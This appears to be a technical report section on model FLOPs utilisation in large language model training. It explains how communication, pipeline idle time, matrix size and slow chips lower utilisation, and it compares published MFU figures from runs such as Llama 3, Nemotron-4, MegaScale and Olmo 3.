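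*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) tested fused kernels on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The next table compares four runs on 64 A100s that split the model across the chips in the same way.

| Kernels | MFU |
|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch attention | 37.9% |
| Megatron-LM's fused attention kernel | 43.1% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 47.2% |
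| FlashAttention-2 and fused normalisation | 53.7% |

Adding fused normalisation to FlashAttention-2 raised MFU from at most 55.5% to 70.6%. About five of the 15 percentage points came from the faster kernel. The rest came from the memory it saved, which let the whole model fit on each GPU instead of being split.

The 70.6% utilisation figure is about three percentage points too high by the usual counting rule, which excludes the input embedding. The published step time implies that the team included the embedding, which is large in this model because the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. This does not affect comparisons between runs of the same model.

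### Communication that computation does not hide

Chips can exchange data while they calculate, because separate circuits handle the transfers. Communication lowers utilisation only when the chips have to wait for it. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) calls this exposed communication and measures it on up to 2,048 H100s.

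The experiments used fully sharded data parallelism, which saves memory by dividing the parameters, gradients and optimiser data among the chips. The chips gather the full parameters when needed, then combine the gradients and divide them up again. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, each chip processed two sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, regardless of the number of chips. From 128 to 2,048 chips, throughput per chip fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips trained only 10 times as fast. Power draw per chip fell by only 6%, so each token took about 50% more energy.

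The software passes data around a ring of chips, so the delay grows with the number of chips even though the volume of data hardly changes. The volume itself does not explain the loss of utilisation. The model's parameters take up 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and each eight-GPU machine receives about that much twice per step, once as parameters and once as gradients. At the network's rated speed of 400 gigabytes per second per machine, this takes 0.07 seconds, while the arithmetic takes at least 0.35 seconds.

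Tensor parallelism shortens the ring because, if four chips share each layer, each chip exchanges parameters and gradients with only a quarter as many others. At 2,048 chips, Fernandez and colleagues increased throughput by 52.6% this way, while power draw rose by only 30 watts per chip. If the baseline was the run described above, this would restore throughput per chip to about 96% of its level at 128 chips. Most of the measured loss would then come from how the team divided the work, not from the number of chips.

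Tensor parallelism adds its own communication because the chips sharing a layer must combine their results before the next layer can start. It works best within one machine, where NVIDIA's NVLink connections are much faster than the network between machines. In these tests, exposed communication rose sharply when groups exceeded eight chips and so spanned several machines.

Faster chips make communication harder to hide because the computation finishes sooner. The team ran the same workload on A100s and H100s with the best layout for each.

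| | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | 312 | 990 | 3.2 |
| Memory speed (TB/s) | 2 | 3.35 | 1.7 |
| NVLink speed (GB/s) | 600 | 900 | 1.5 |
| Network speed per machine (GB/s) | 200 | 400 | 2.0 |
| MFU | 59.7% | 40.8% | 0.7 |
| Model TFLOP/s per chip | 186 | 404 | 2.2 |

The H100 trained more than twice as fast as the A100 despite its lower MFU. But newer chips do not always have lower utilisation. The A100 had a higher MFU than the older V100, partly because the V100 lacked well-optimised software.

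Longer sequences also help hide communication, since they give each chip more arithmetic to do without increasing the parameters it has to exchange. But sequence length also affects how the model learns, so a team can't choose it for speed alone.

### Idle time in pipelines

In pipeline parallelism, a batch passes through the stages in smaller pieces called micro-batches. With PP stages, the last stage cannot start until the first micro-batch has passed through the other PP − 1. In the backward pass, the first stage must likewise wait for the other PP − 1. If each stage processes M micro-batches per training step, its idle time is (PP − 1)/M times its computing time.

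Interleaving reduces this wait. Instead of one block of consecutive layers, each stage gets V smaller blocks from different parts of the model. Each block takes 1/V as long to run, so work reaches the last stage sooner:

idle time ÷ computing time = (PP − 1) / (V × M).

With 16 stages and an assumed V of 4, idle time is 15/128, or 12%, of computing time for 32 micro-batches and 23% for 16. Some papers instead give idle time as a share of total time, which is (PP − 1) / (PP − 1 + V × M). By that measure, the two figures are 10% and 19%.

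The formula shows why adding chips at a fixed batch size lowers utilisation. Suppose a batch contains 2,048 sequences and each micro-batch contains one. If the model is split into 16 stages and eight chips share each layer, one copy of the model occupies 128 chips. Adding chips adds copies, so each copy processes fewer of the batch's micro-batches.

| Chips | Copies of the model | Micro-batches per copy | Idle time ÷ computing time | Relative speed |
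|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32 | 64 | 6% | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 64 | 32 | 12% | 1.90 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 16 | 23% | 3.43 |

Doubling the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384 would reduce MFU from 43% to about 39% if nothing else changed. Llama 3 405B's MFU fell less, from 43% to 41%, when Meta doubled the number of chips.

Using fewer stages would barely help. Each copy would need fewer chips, so there would be more copies and fewer micro-batches for each. If n is the number of chips, TP the number that share each layer, B the number of sequences in the batch and b the number in a micro-batch, then

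idle time ÷ computing time ≈ (n × b) / (V × TP × B).

For a given schedule, idle time depends mainly on the number of chips per sequence in the batch, and the number of pipeline stages has little separate effect.

A larger V reduces idle time but makes each micro-batch move between chips more often. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, think this trade-off is usually favourable because stages exchange relatively little data. The interleaved schedule they describe needs at least as many micro-batches as stages and uses more activation memory.

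Zero-bubble scheduling can remove all the idle time. In the backward pass, earlier stages need the gradients for a layer's inputs, but no other stage needs the gradients for its parameters. A chip can therefore delay calculating the parameter gradients until it would otherwise be idle. One version of this method needs at least 2 × PP − 1 micro-batches and about twice as much memory as interleaving. A 16-stage pipeline would need at least 31 micro-batches, so this version would suit the 8,192-chip run in the table but not the 16,384-chip run.

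### Small matrices

Splitting a model across more chips leaves each chip with smaller matrices. If a matrix multiplication is too small, reading and writing the numbers takes longer than the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that for 8-bit numbers on an H100, the two times are equal when both matrices measure about 896 × 896.

A single small dimension is enough to lower utilisation. Multiplying an 8,192 × 8,192 parameter matrix by data for only 128 tokens allows about 124 multiplications and additions per byte of memory traffic. The H100 needs 299 to reach its peak rate, so utilisation could not exceed 42%.

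Each matrix multiplication also takes a minimum amount of time, which was about 4.5 microseconds on an A100 with NVIDIA's standard library. At its peak rate, the chip could multiply two 512 × 512 matrices in 0.9 microseconds, so this minimum alone would limit utilisation to 19%. Current training runs are far above the minimum, since their matrix multiplications typically take 1 to 10 milliseconds.

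Hagemann and colleagues measured how splitting layers affects utilisation when they trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 128 A100s. All three runs in the table used 16 chips per copy of the model and one sequence per micro-batch.

| Chips sharing each layer | Pipeline stages | Idle time ÷ computing time (calculated) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.7% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.2% | 50.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.4% | 40.6% |

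MFU fell by more than 14 percentage points even though the pipeline had less idle time. Smaller matrices and the extra communication within each layer must have added far more time than the shorter pipeline saved.

The team also tried many layouts for a 30-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s. In the 24 runs that fit in memory, MFU ranged from 46.7% to 62.0%. The fastest run used four pipeline stages without splitting any layer across chips. The slowest also used four stages but split every layer among four chips, and it took 33% longer per step with the same batch size.

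Larger micro-batches recovered some of the loss by giving each multiplication more tokens to process. When four chips shared each layer in a four-stage pipeline with sequence parallelism, MFU was 50.9% for micro-batches of one sequence, 54.3% for two and 57.5% for four. But larger micro-batches use more memory, which can force a team to split the model further or recompute activations. Hagemann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with one sequence per micro-batch and splitting the model as little as possible.

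### Slow chips and uneven stages

In ordinary data-parallel training, no chip can finish a step until all the copies of the model have combined their gradients, so the slowest chip determines how long the step takes. If one chip takes 10% longer than the rest and the whole step becomes 10% longer as a result, a run that would have had an MFU of 45% has about 41% instead.

Large jobs are more likely to include a slow chip. If one chip in 10,000 is running slowly at any given time, a 64-chip job has a 0.6% chance of including at least one, compared with 81% for a 16,384-chip job. Quickly replacing slow chips limits the drop in utilisation, but the operator has to find them first and keep spare machines available.

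Uneven work across pipeline stages also lowers utilisation, because the other stages have to wait for the slowest one. The output layer of Llama 3 405B has about two thirds as many parameters as one of its transformer layers, so adding it to a stage with eight transformer layers would give that stage about 8% more work than the others. To balance the pipeline, Meta gave the first and last stages one fewer transformer layer each.

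### What happens when a team adds chips

How adding chips affects utilisation depends largely on whether the model or the batch grows too. Korthikanti and colleagues increased the batch in proportion to the number of chips, while Google tested two ways of increasing the model's size. Hagemann and colleagues' separate sweeps include several pairs of runs with the same model, batch and layout on different numbers of chips.

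| Model and chip | What grew with the number of chips | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 billion parameters, A100 | Batch | 280 → 2,240 | 56.0% → 54.2% |
| 32 billion to 1 trillion, TPU v4 | Model, in proportion | 64 to 2,048 | 45–56% across the series |
| 18 to 101 billion, TPU v4 | Model, by the square root | 64 to 2,048 | 44–50% across the series |
| 13 billion, A100 | Nothing | 32 → 64 | 69.7% → 70.6% |
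| 13 billion with 8,192-token sequences, A100 | Nothing | 64 → 128 | 62.8% → 59.4% |
| 65 billion, A100 | Nothing | 64 → 128 | 57.4% → 55.1% |
| 30 billion, A100 | Nothing | 64 → 256 | 62.0% → 46.8% |

In the 530-billion-parameter test, the amount of work per copy of the model stayed the same. The only added step was exchanging gradients among eight copies, which lengthened each training step from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds. The team did not overlap this exchange with the backward pass, but expected that overlapping them would remove nearly all of the increase.

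Google reports that efficiency held steady or improved as the model and system grew. Its square-root series was the harder test because the number of chips grew 32-fold while the model grew only 5.7-fold. This scaling follows research on how best to use a given amount of training compute, and each model could have trained on the recommended number of tokens in about 50 days. Both series were short benchmarks on synthetic data.

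At a fixed batch size, the 30-billion-parameter model trained only three times as fast on four times as many chips. Each copy of the model processed 32 micro-batches per step instead of 128, which increased pipeline idle time from 2.3% to 9.4% of computing time. That accounts for about four of the 15 percentage points of utilisation lost. Each chip in the larger run also had a quarter as much computation to overlap with the exchange of gradients, which probably explains much of the rest. Other differences may have contributed, since the two runs came from separate sweeps.

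The best layout also changed. On 256 chips, MFU was 49.2% when two chips shared each layer and 46.8% when each chip held whole layers, although sharing layers had been slower on 64 chips. Sharing helps with more chips because it halves the number of copies of the model, so each copy processes twice as many micro-batches.

Fernandez and colleagues found a steeper decline with a 7-billion-parameter model. When they went from 16 to 256 H100s and kept the batch at 32 sequences, MFU fell from 40% to less than 15%, so sixteen times as many chips gave less than six times the speed. The batch contained only about 131,000 tokens, far fewer than the millions in a large training run. But MFU still fell by more than 30% when they trained 7- and 70-billion-parameter models on 512 to 2,048 GPUs at a fixed batch size.

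### How far training could scale

Under a widely used rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a dense model with N parameters takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOPs to train. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. If the batch and the number of layers stay the same, each layer's matrix multiplications become only ten times as large, so each chip gets a tenth as much work per multiplication. As models keep growing this way, moving the data eventually takes longer than the arithmetic.

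Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated when this would happen by simulating training runs and searching for the fastest way to divide the work. Their simplified calculations assume a three-month run, a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 blocks. In the full simulation, batch size and depth grow slowly with model size. They define the end of efficient scaling as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

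For dense models, this point came at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs on V100s, 3 × 10²⁸ on A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100s. The limit is slightly lower for the H100 than for the A100 because arithmetic speed increased more than network speed between the two. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs would need at least 2.6 million H100s for three months, even at 100% utilisation. The largest runs in 2024 were about a hundredth of that size, and the paper's projected growth would reach the limit in about three years.

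Beyond this point, more chips still speed up training, but less efficiently. The absolute limit comes from the fixed delay in each operation. The paper assumes that a matrix multiplication and the related communication take at least 9 microseconds together. Each of the 100 blocks has two multiplications in the forward pass and at least two more, one after another, in the backward pass. A training step therefore takes at least

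400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months, which is 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens at 4 million tokens per step. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs. Under these assumptions, adding more chips could not make a larger run finish within three months.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the uncertainty in these estimates at one or two orders of magnitude. The limit depends on the square of the ratio of batch size to depth, so doubling the batch size quadruples it. The estimates are also optimistic because they leave out hardware failures, recomputation and the comparisons between tokens in attention.

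Fernandez and colleagues saw losses above 128 H100s, while the simulation puts the limit at millions. The results are compatible because the experiments kept the model small and gave each chip little work, whereas the simulation increased the model's size and chose the best layout at every scale. The simulation estimates how far training could scale with very good engineering, but it is little help in predicting the MFU a particular team will reach.

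### Larger groups of closely connected chips

The H100 systems in both studies used NVLink only within machines of eight GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements, including a hypothetical network that connects any number of H100s at NVLink speed.

| Hardware | End of efficient scaling, dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in machines of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs | 7 × 10²⁸ |
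| All delays reduced tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed and tenfold shorter delays | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network speed and tenfold shorter delays | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

Faster connections and shorter delays help far more together than separately. According to the paper, a tenfold reduction in delays is close to the most that current kinds of hardware could achieve. The mixture-of-experts results assume each token goes to one expert and all experts get equal work. Many current models send each token to several experts, which requires more communication.

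NVIDIA's GB200 racks have since extended NVLink from eight GPUs to 72. Fernandez and colleagues expected larger groups like this to reduce exposed communication, because more of the traffic can stay on fast connections. Tensor parallelism, for example, can now span more than eight GPUs without using the slower network.

The simplified formula in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper gives a rough estimate of how much this could raise the limit. It treats each group of connected chips as one large chip and includes only the network between groups. For a 72-GPU rack with the GB200's peak BF16 rate, 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per chip, and the same network speed per chip as the H100 systems, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, ten times the H100 figure. This is probably too high, because the formula leaves out the time data takes to move within the rack.

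Faster chips offset part of this gain. A GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's BF16 peak rate but only twice its NVLink speed, so each chip has less computation time in which to hide communication. Larger groups can therefore raise the limit on scaling without raising the MFU of an ordinary run.

### Larger batches and shallower models

Changes to training methods could move the limit further than better hardware could. The main candidates are larger batches, which give the chips more work per step, and models with fewer but wider layers, which have fewer operations that must run in sequence.

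A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient. Above a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra tokens improve the estimate very little, and the model would learn more if the team used them for further steps instead. Enlarging the batch would still raise MFU, because MFU does not measure how much the model learns.

Nobody knows exactly how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate assumes that it rises with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a million times as much compute could use a batch ten times as large. DeepSeek researchers reported growth closer to the cube root, which would allow a batch about 100 times as large. With DeepSeek's rule, the simulated limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOPs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were trained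 on more data than the 20-token rule recommends.

Wider, shallower models may perform worse for the same amount of compute, and the paper found little good research on how much worse. Fernandez and colleagues suggest another approach, in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results less often. This reduces communication, but the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can affect how well they learn.

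Cost may limit training runs before any of these technical limits do. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices of about $3.50 per hour for an H100.

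## Published figures for dense models

Published MFU figures for dense language models range from below 20% to 68%. Since 2022, most runs on more than a thousand chips have reported between 38% and 55%. The spread comes partly from how well teams used their chips and partly from how they calculated MFU.

### Google's 2022 comparison

Few developers had published comparable figures when Google introduced MFU, so its researchers calculated the first ones in the PaLM paper, for OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron–Turing NLG. Google's benchmarking note repeated these figures and added results from a set of NVIDIA tests, which Google converted from HFU to MFU by multiplying by 0.75.

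Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) reported the NVIDIA tests in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. Their largest model, with a trillion parameters, ran at 502,000 TFLOP/s on 3,072 A100s, or 163 TFLOP/s per GPU. This is 52% of the peak rate, or 39% after Google's conversion.

The table adds two other sets of 2022 results to Google's comparison. All the runs used 16-bit formats.

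| Year | Run | Parameters | Chips | Format | Measure reported | Recomputation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | V100s, number not given | 16-bit | MFU 21% | Not given | Google |
| 2021 | Gopher | 280 billion | 4,096 TPU v3 | 16-bit | MFU 32% | Not given | Google |
| 2021 | Megatron benchmarks | 1.7 billion to 1 trillion | 32 to 3,072 A100s | 16-bit | HFU, converted to MFU of 32–39% | Full | Narayanan and colleagues, converted by Google |
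| 2022 | Megatron–Turing NLG | 530 billion | 2,240 A100s | 16-bit | MFU 30% | Not given | Google |
| 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | MFU 46% | About three quarters of the forward pass | Google |
| 2022 | GLM-130B | 130 billion | 768 A100s | 16-bit | MFU 32.5%, HFU 43.3% | Full | *GLM-130B* |
| 2022 | Short test | 530 billion | 2,240 A100s | 16-bit | MFU 54.2% | Selective | Korthikanti and colleagues |

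Google had a commercial interest in this comparison because the note promotes its TPU v4 chips. But the low figures for A100s are credible, because Narayanan and colleagues and the GLM-130B team measured utilisation in the same range.

The software of the time limited these figures more than the A100 did. In the same year, Korthikanti and colleagues reached an MFU of 54.2%, about 24 points above Megatron–Turing NLG, with a model of the same size on the same number of A100s. Their MFU was 42.1% with full recomputation, so avoiding most recomputation accounts for about half of the difference. The rest has no single known cause, but their result came from a short test, which avoids some of the slow periods of a real training run.

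PaLM's 46% is hard to compare with the other figures because PaLM's layers have a different structure. In a standard transformer layer, the feed-forward part has to wait for the attention part's output. In PaLM, the two parts take the same input and run in parallel, so chips that share a layer can combine their results once instead of twice. The number of operations is almost the same, but the chips spend less time waiting. Google notes in its table that PaLM's MFU is not directly comparable for this reason.

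*MegaScale* (2024), a paper on ByteDance's training software, reports that parallel layers alone raised the MFU of a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs from 47.7% to 52.3%, a 10% increase in speed. If PaLM gained as much, its MFU with standard layers would have been about 42%. This is a rough estimate, because PaLM ran on different chips and on 24 times as many of them.

### Llama 3 405B

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the MFU of Llama 3 405B for three configurations, each with about 16 million tokens per batch. As a check on the published percentages, the last column of the table shows MFU recalculated using the H100's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

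| H100s | Sequence length | Copies of the model | Sequences per copy | TFLOP/s per GPU | Published MFU | TFLOP/s ÷ 989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 64 | 32 | 430 | 43% | 43.5% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 128 | 16 | 400 | 41% | 40.4% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 8 | 16 | 380 | 38% | 38.4% |

The second percentage would be 40% if the GPUs ran at exactly 400 TFLOP/s. Rounding probably explains the difference. If Meta rounded the rates to the nearest ten, an actual rate between 401 and 405 TFLOP/s would appear as 400 and give an MFU of 41%.

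MFU fell from 43% to 41% because Meta doubled the number of GPUs without enlarging the batch, which increased idle time in the pipeline. Training still ran about 1.9 times as fast.

MFU fell to 38% when sequences became 16 times as long. To fit them in memory, Meta divided each sequence among 16 GPUs, so each copy of the model occupied 2,048 GPUs. Before computing attention, each GPU had to collect keys and values from the others in its group, and it did not overlap this step with computation. Meta considered the delay small because Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, which leaves relatively few keys and values to send.

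The 38% is also the least certain of the three figures, because Meta does not state how it counted attention. At a sequence length of 131,072 tokens, the model needs 5.7 trillion FLOPs per token if every pair of tokens counts and 4.0 trillion if only half do. If the published figure uses the full count, the half count would give 27%. At 8,192 tokens, the same change would lower the 41% figure only to about 39%. Llama 3 also masks attention between documents, which further reduces the required operations.

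Meta used only about 800 billion of the 15.6 trillion training tokens to extend the context, and it did so in six stages, so fewer still were in full-length sequences. None of the three figures covers the first 2.87 trillion tokens, when batches were smaller. Throughput also varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds.

During one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, mostly for maintenance. It attributes about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The paper puts the share caused by GPUs at 58.7%, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. The table of causes lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, although 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. With that correction, GPU problems caused 64% of the unexpected interruptions.

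Effective training time still exceeded 90%, and engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in the 54 days. If the 90% figure applies to this period, each interruption reduced effective training time by less than 17 minutes on average. An MFU of 41% and an effective training time of 90% give a utilisation of about 37% over the elapsed time.

### Other large runs from 2024

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on up to 6,144 H100s. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives MFU for three stages of training. The team increased both the batch size and the number of GPUs from one stage to the next.

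| H100s | Sequences per batch | Sequences per copy | Seconds per step | MFU | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 768 | 48 | 10.3 | 42.4% | 200 billion |
| 3,072 | 1,536 | 48 | 10.3 | 42.3% | 200 billion |
| 6,144 | 2,304 | 36 | 8.0 | 41.0% | 7.6 trillion |

Doubling the number of GPUs barely changed MFU while each copy of the model had the same amount of work. MFU fell only in the last stage, when the batch grew more slowly than the number of GPUs.

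The report contains enough detail to work out how FLOPs were counted. The model has 96 layers, a width of 18,432 and 4,096-token sequences. Counting all token pairs in attention and leaving out the input embedding gives 2.1 trillion FLOPs per token. In the last stage, this comes to 404 TFLOP/s per GPU and an MFU of 40.9%, which matches the published 41.0% to within the rounding of the step time. Counting half of the pairs would give 40.0%.

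ByteDance reports a higher MFU on a larger number of older GPUs. In a benchmark on 12,288 GPUs with the A100's peak rate, its MegaScale system trained a 175-billion-parameter model at 55.2% MFU, compared with 41.2% for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. With the batch fixed at 6,144 sequences, increasing the number of GPUs from 3,072 to 12,288 lowered MFU from 59.1% to 55.2% for MegaScale and from 48.7% to 41.2% for Megatron-LM.

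MegaScale reports an MFU of 55.2% for its largest run, but the published total of 2,166.3 petaFLOP/s would give 56.5%. The total is probably a typo for 2,116.3, which would give 55.2% and also fit the reported number of tokens per second.

The 14-point lead over Megatron-LM is not all due to better software, because MegaScale also changed the model. In the test on 256 GPUs, ByteDance's engineers added their improvements one at a time:

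| Change | MFU gained (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Parallel layers | 4.6 |
| Sliding-window attention | 1.0 |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 6.2 |
| Faster kernels | 1.7 |
| Other software changes | 1.1 |
| A batch three times as large, with a different optimiser | 3.0 |

Changes to the model and the training method account for 8.6 of the 17.6 points. ByteDance tested these changes on a 13-billion-parameter model and found that they did not harm learning, but a team that needs standard layers or a smaller batch could not expect the full gain.

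Apple reported a sustained MFU of about 52% for AFM-server, a dense model it trained in 2024 on 8,192 of Google's TPU v4 chips. It did not disclose the model's parameter count. The chips formed eight groups of 1,024, and the slower network between groups carried only the gradients exchanged between copies of the model. Apple predicted that a batch of about 3,072 sequences would be best for learning, but chose 4,096 partly to use the chips better. It found that results barely changed with batches between half and twice the predicted size.

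### Olmo 3 on GPUs and TPUs

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that the 7-billion-parameter model processed 7,700 tokens per second on each H100, at roughly 43% MFU, and the 32-billion-parameter model processed 1,960, at roughly 41%. Both used BF16 throughout and 8,192-token sequences.

Olmo 3's published MFU of 43% matches a count of all token pairs in every layer, which gives about 55 billion FLOPs per token. But three quarters of the model's layers limit attention to a window of 4,096 tokens. Counting only the pairs the model uses would give about 47 billion FLOPs per token and an MFU of about 37%.

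The 41% for the larger model was probably calculated by a different rule. At 1,960 tokens per second, it implies 207 billion FLOPs per token. Six FLOPs for each of 32 billion parameters account for 192 billion, leaving 15 billion for attention. The same calculation for the small model's published figure leaves 13 billion. A model more than four times as large should need considerably more attention FLOPs than the small one, so the two percentages are not good evidence that the small model used its GPUs better.

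*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, September 2026) describes how Google engineers trained the same model on TPUs. The main stage covered about 5.93 trillion tokens on Ironwood, a recent TPU, with an MFU of 44.5%. For the next stage, the team switched to the older TPU v5p and reached 57.4% MFU.

These percentages may understate the gap between Google's run and Ai2's. If Google used MaxText's current counting rule, which halves attention FLOPs and adjusts for sliding windows, the comparable figure for Ai2's H100s is about 37% rather than 43%.

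The team also tested whether a different model shape would suit the chip better. Olmo 3 has 32 attention heads, each of width 128, while Ironwood multiplies matrices in blocks of 256 × 256. A version with 16 heads of width 256 had the same number of parameters and FLOPs but ran 12.4% faster, and its loss matched the original's over the 120-billion-token test. At that speed, an MFU of 44.5% would become about 50%. The full training run kept the original shape.

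Late in the main stage, the team lost three quarters of its TPUs. Each remaining chip then processed four times as much of the batch, and the speed per chip changed by less than 1%. For a model this small, even the larger group of chips must have had enough computation to hide most of its communication.

### One model with several programs

*AXLearn* (2025), a paper by Apple engineers on the company's own software, compares training programs on identical hardware. The engineers trained two Llama 2 models with 1,024 sequences per batch.

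| Software | 7B, 256 H100s | 70B, 512 H100s | 7B, 256 TPU v5p | 70B, 512 TPU v5p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's sharded data parallelism | 29.9% | 34.7% | 46.7% | Out of memory |
| Megatron-LM | 44.9% | 47.2% | Not supported | Not supported |
| MaxText | 54.7% | 39.1% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| AXLearn | 54.2% | 40.0% | 66.2% | 68.0% |

On Amazon's Trainium2 chips, AXLearn reached only 24.2% with the smaller model and 25.0% with the larger. Apple may have tuned AXLearn, its own software, more carefully than the alternatives, but on H100s Megatron-LM was still the fastest with the 70-billion-parameter model, and MaxText was slightly ahead with the smaller one.

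The same paper gives figures for two of Apple's production models on TPUs. For a 70-billion-parameter model, MFU fell from 63.0% on 256 chips to 52.4% on 4,096. A 150-billion-parameter model reached 40.6% on 8,192 chips and 37.6% on 32,768. The larger model had a sixteenth as much text per chip, because a bigger total batch would have harmed training. Its lower MFU therefore results from training on so many chips and does not show that larger models are inherently less efficient.

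### Smaller runs from 2025 and 2026

Several university and public research groups have published figures for smaller models. Their results vary more than those of the largest runs.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper on the 6.9-billion-parameter run mentioned earlier, reports an MFU of 56%, but this figure is actually the HFU. The MFU was about 41%.

*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports 157–201 TFLOP/s per A100 (50–64% of peak) and 320–395 TFLOP/s per H100 (32–40% of peak) on European supercomputers. The runs used Megatron-LM on hundreds of GPUs.

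*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese models, reports 144 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 46% of peak, for a 7-billion-parameter test model on 256 A100s. The model processed 774,000 tokens per second in total, which implies 6.8 FLOPs per parameter per token. The software recomputed activations, but a count that included a full repeat of the forward pass would be at least 8, so the 46% is probably an MFU.

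A run on very few chips can have an ordinary MFU. *Neurograf v1* (2026) trained a family of Romanian models on four H100s. One of the smaller models reached 51.9%, and the 6-billion-parameter model reached 41.8%, about the same as Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s.

The lowest recent figures come from *Mecellem Models* (2026), which continued training two Qwen3 models on Turkish legal text. Median MFU was 20.3–20.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 18.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, even excluding time spent on checkpoints and validation. MFU was probably low because each GPU had too little work. The larger model's throughput of 2.57 million tokens per second implies more than 300 H100s, and its batch contained only 400 sequences.

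### Runs from 2024 to 2026 compared

The table lists the main figures together. Where a source gives only FLOP/s, the percentage is the share of the chip's dense 16-bit peak.

| Year | Run | Parameters | Chips | Format | Measure reported | Recomputation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MegaScale benchmark | 175 billion | 12,288 A100-class GPUs | 16-bit peak | MFU 55.2% | Not given | *MegaScale* |
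| 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | 341 billion | 6,144 H100s | BF16 | MFU 41.0% | Not given | *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* |
| 2024 | Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | BF16 | MFU 38–43% | None at 8,192 tokens | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| 2024 | AFM-server | Not disclosed | 8,192 TPU v4 | BF16 | MFU about 52% | Not given | Apple |
| 2025 | Apple production model | 150 billion | 32,768 TPUs | Not given | MFU 37.6% | Not given | *AXLearn* |
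| 2025 | Filtered-data models | 6.9 billion | 128 H100s | BF16 peak | HFU 56%, labelled MFU | Included in the count | *Deep Ignorance* |
| 2025 | Reference models | Several sizes | Hundreds of A100s or H100s | Not given | FLOP/s (50–64% on A100s, 32–40% on H100s) | Not given | *Open-sci-ref-0.02* |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | H100s | BF16 | MFU about 43% and 41% | Not given | *Olmo 3* |
| 2026 | Mecellem | 1.7 and 4 billion | H100s | BF16 | MFU 19–21% | Not given | *Mecellem Models* |
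| 2026 | Tucano 2 test | 7 billion | 256 A100s | BF16 | FLOP/s (46%) | Yes, extent not given | *Tucano 2 Cool* |
| 2026 | Olmo 3 on TPUs | 7 billion | Ironwood, then TPU v5p | Not given | MFU 44.5%, then 57.4% | Tuned for speed | Amirkhanyan and colleagues |
| 2026 | Neurograf v1 | 6 billion | 4 H100s | BF16 | MFU 41.8% | Not given | *Neurograf v1* |
| 2026 | Llama 3 8B test | 8 billion | GB200s | BF16 | MFU 43.6% | Some layers | Hu |

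Model size has little visible effect on its own. On H100s, models with 6, 7, 32, 341 and 405 billion parameters all reported between 41% and 43% in ordinary training. Larger models give each chip larger matrices but must be split further and across more chips, and these effects seem to roughly cancel out.

The type of chip matters more. Olmo 3 7B had a higher MFU on TPU v5p than on either H100s or Ironwood, and the European reference models used a larger share of the A100's peak than of the H100's. But a chip with a higher MFU does not necessarily train a model faster. In Apple's tests with the 70-billion-parameter model, the best program on H100s processed about 1,050 tokens per second per chip at 47.2% MFU. The best program on TPU v5p reached 68.0% MFU but processed only about 700 tokens per second per chip, because that chip's peak rate is less than half the H100's.

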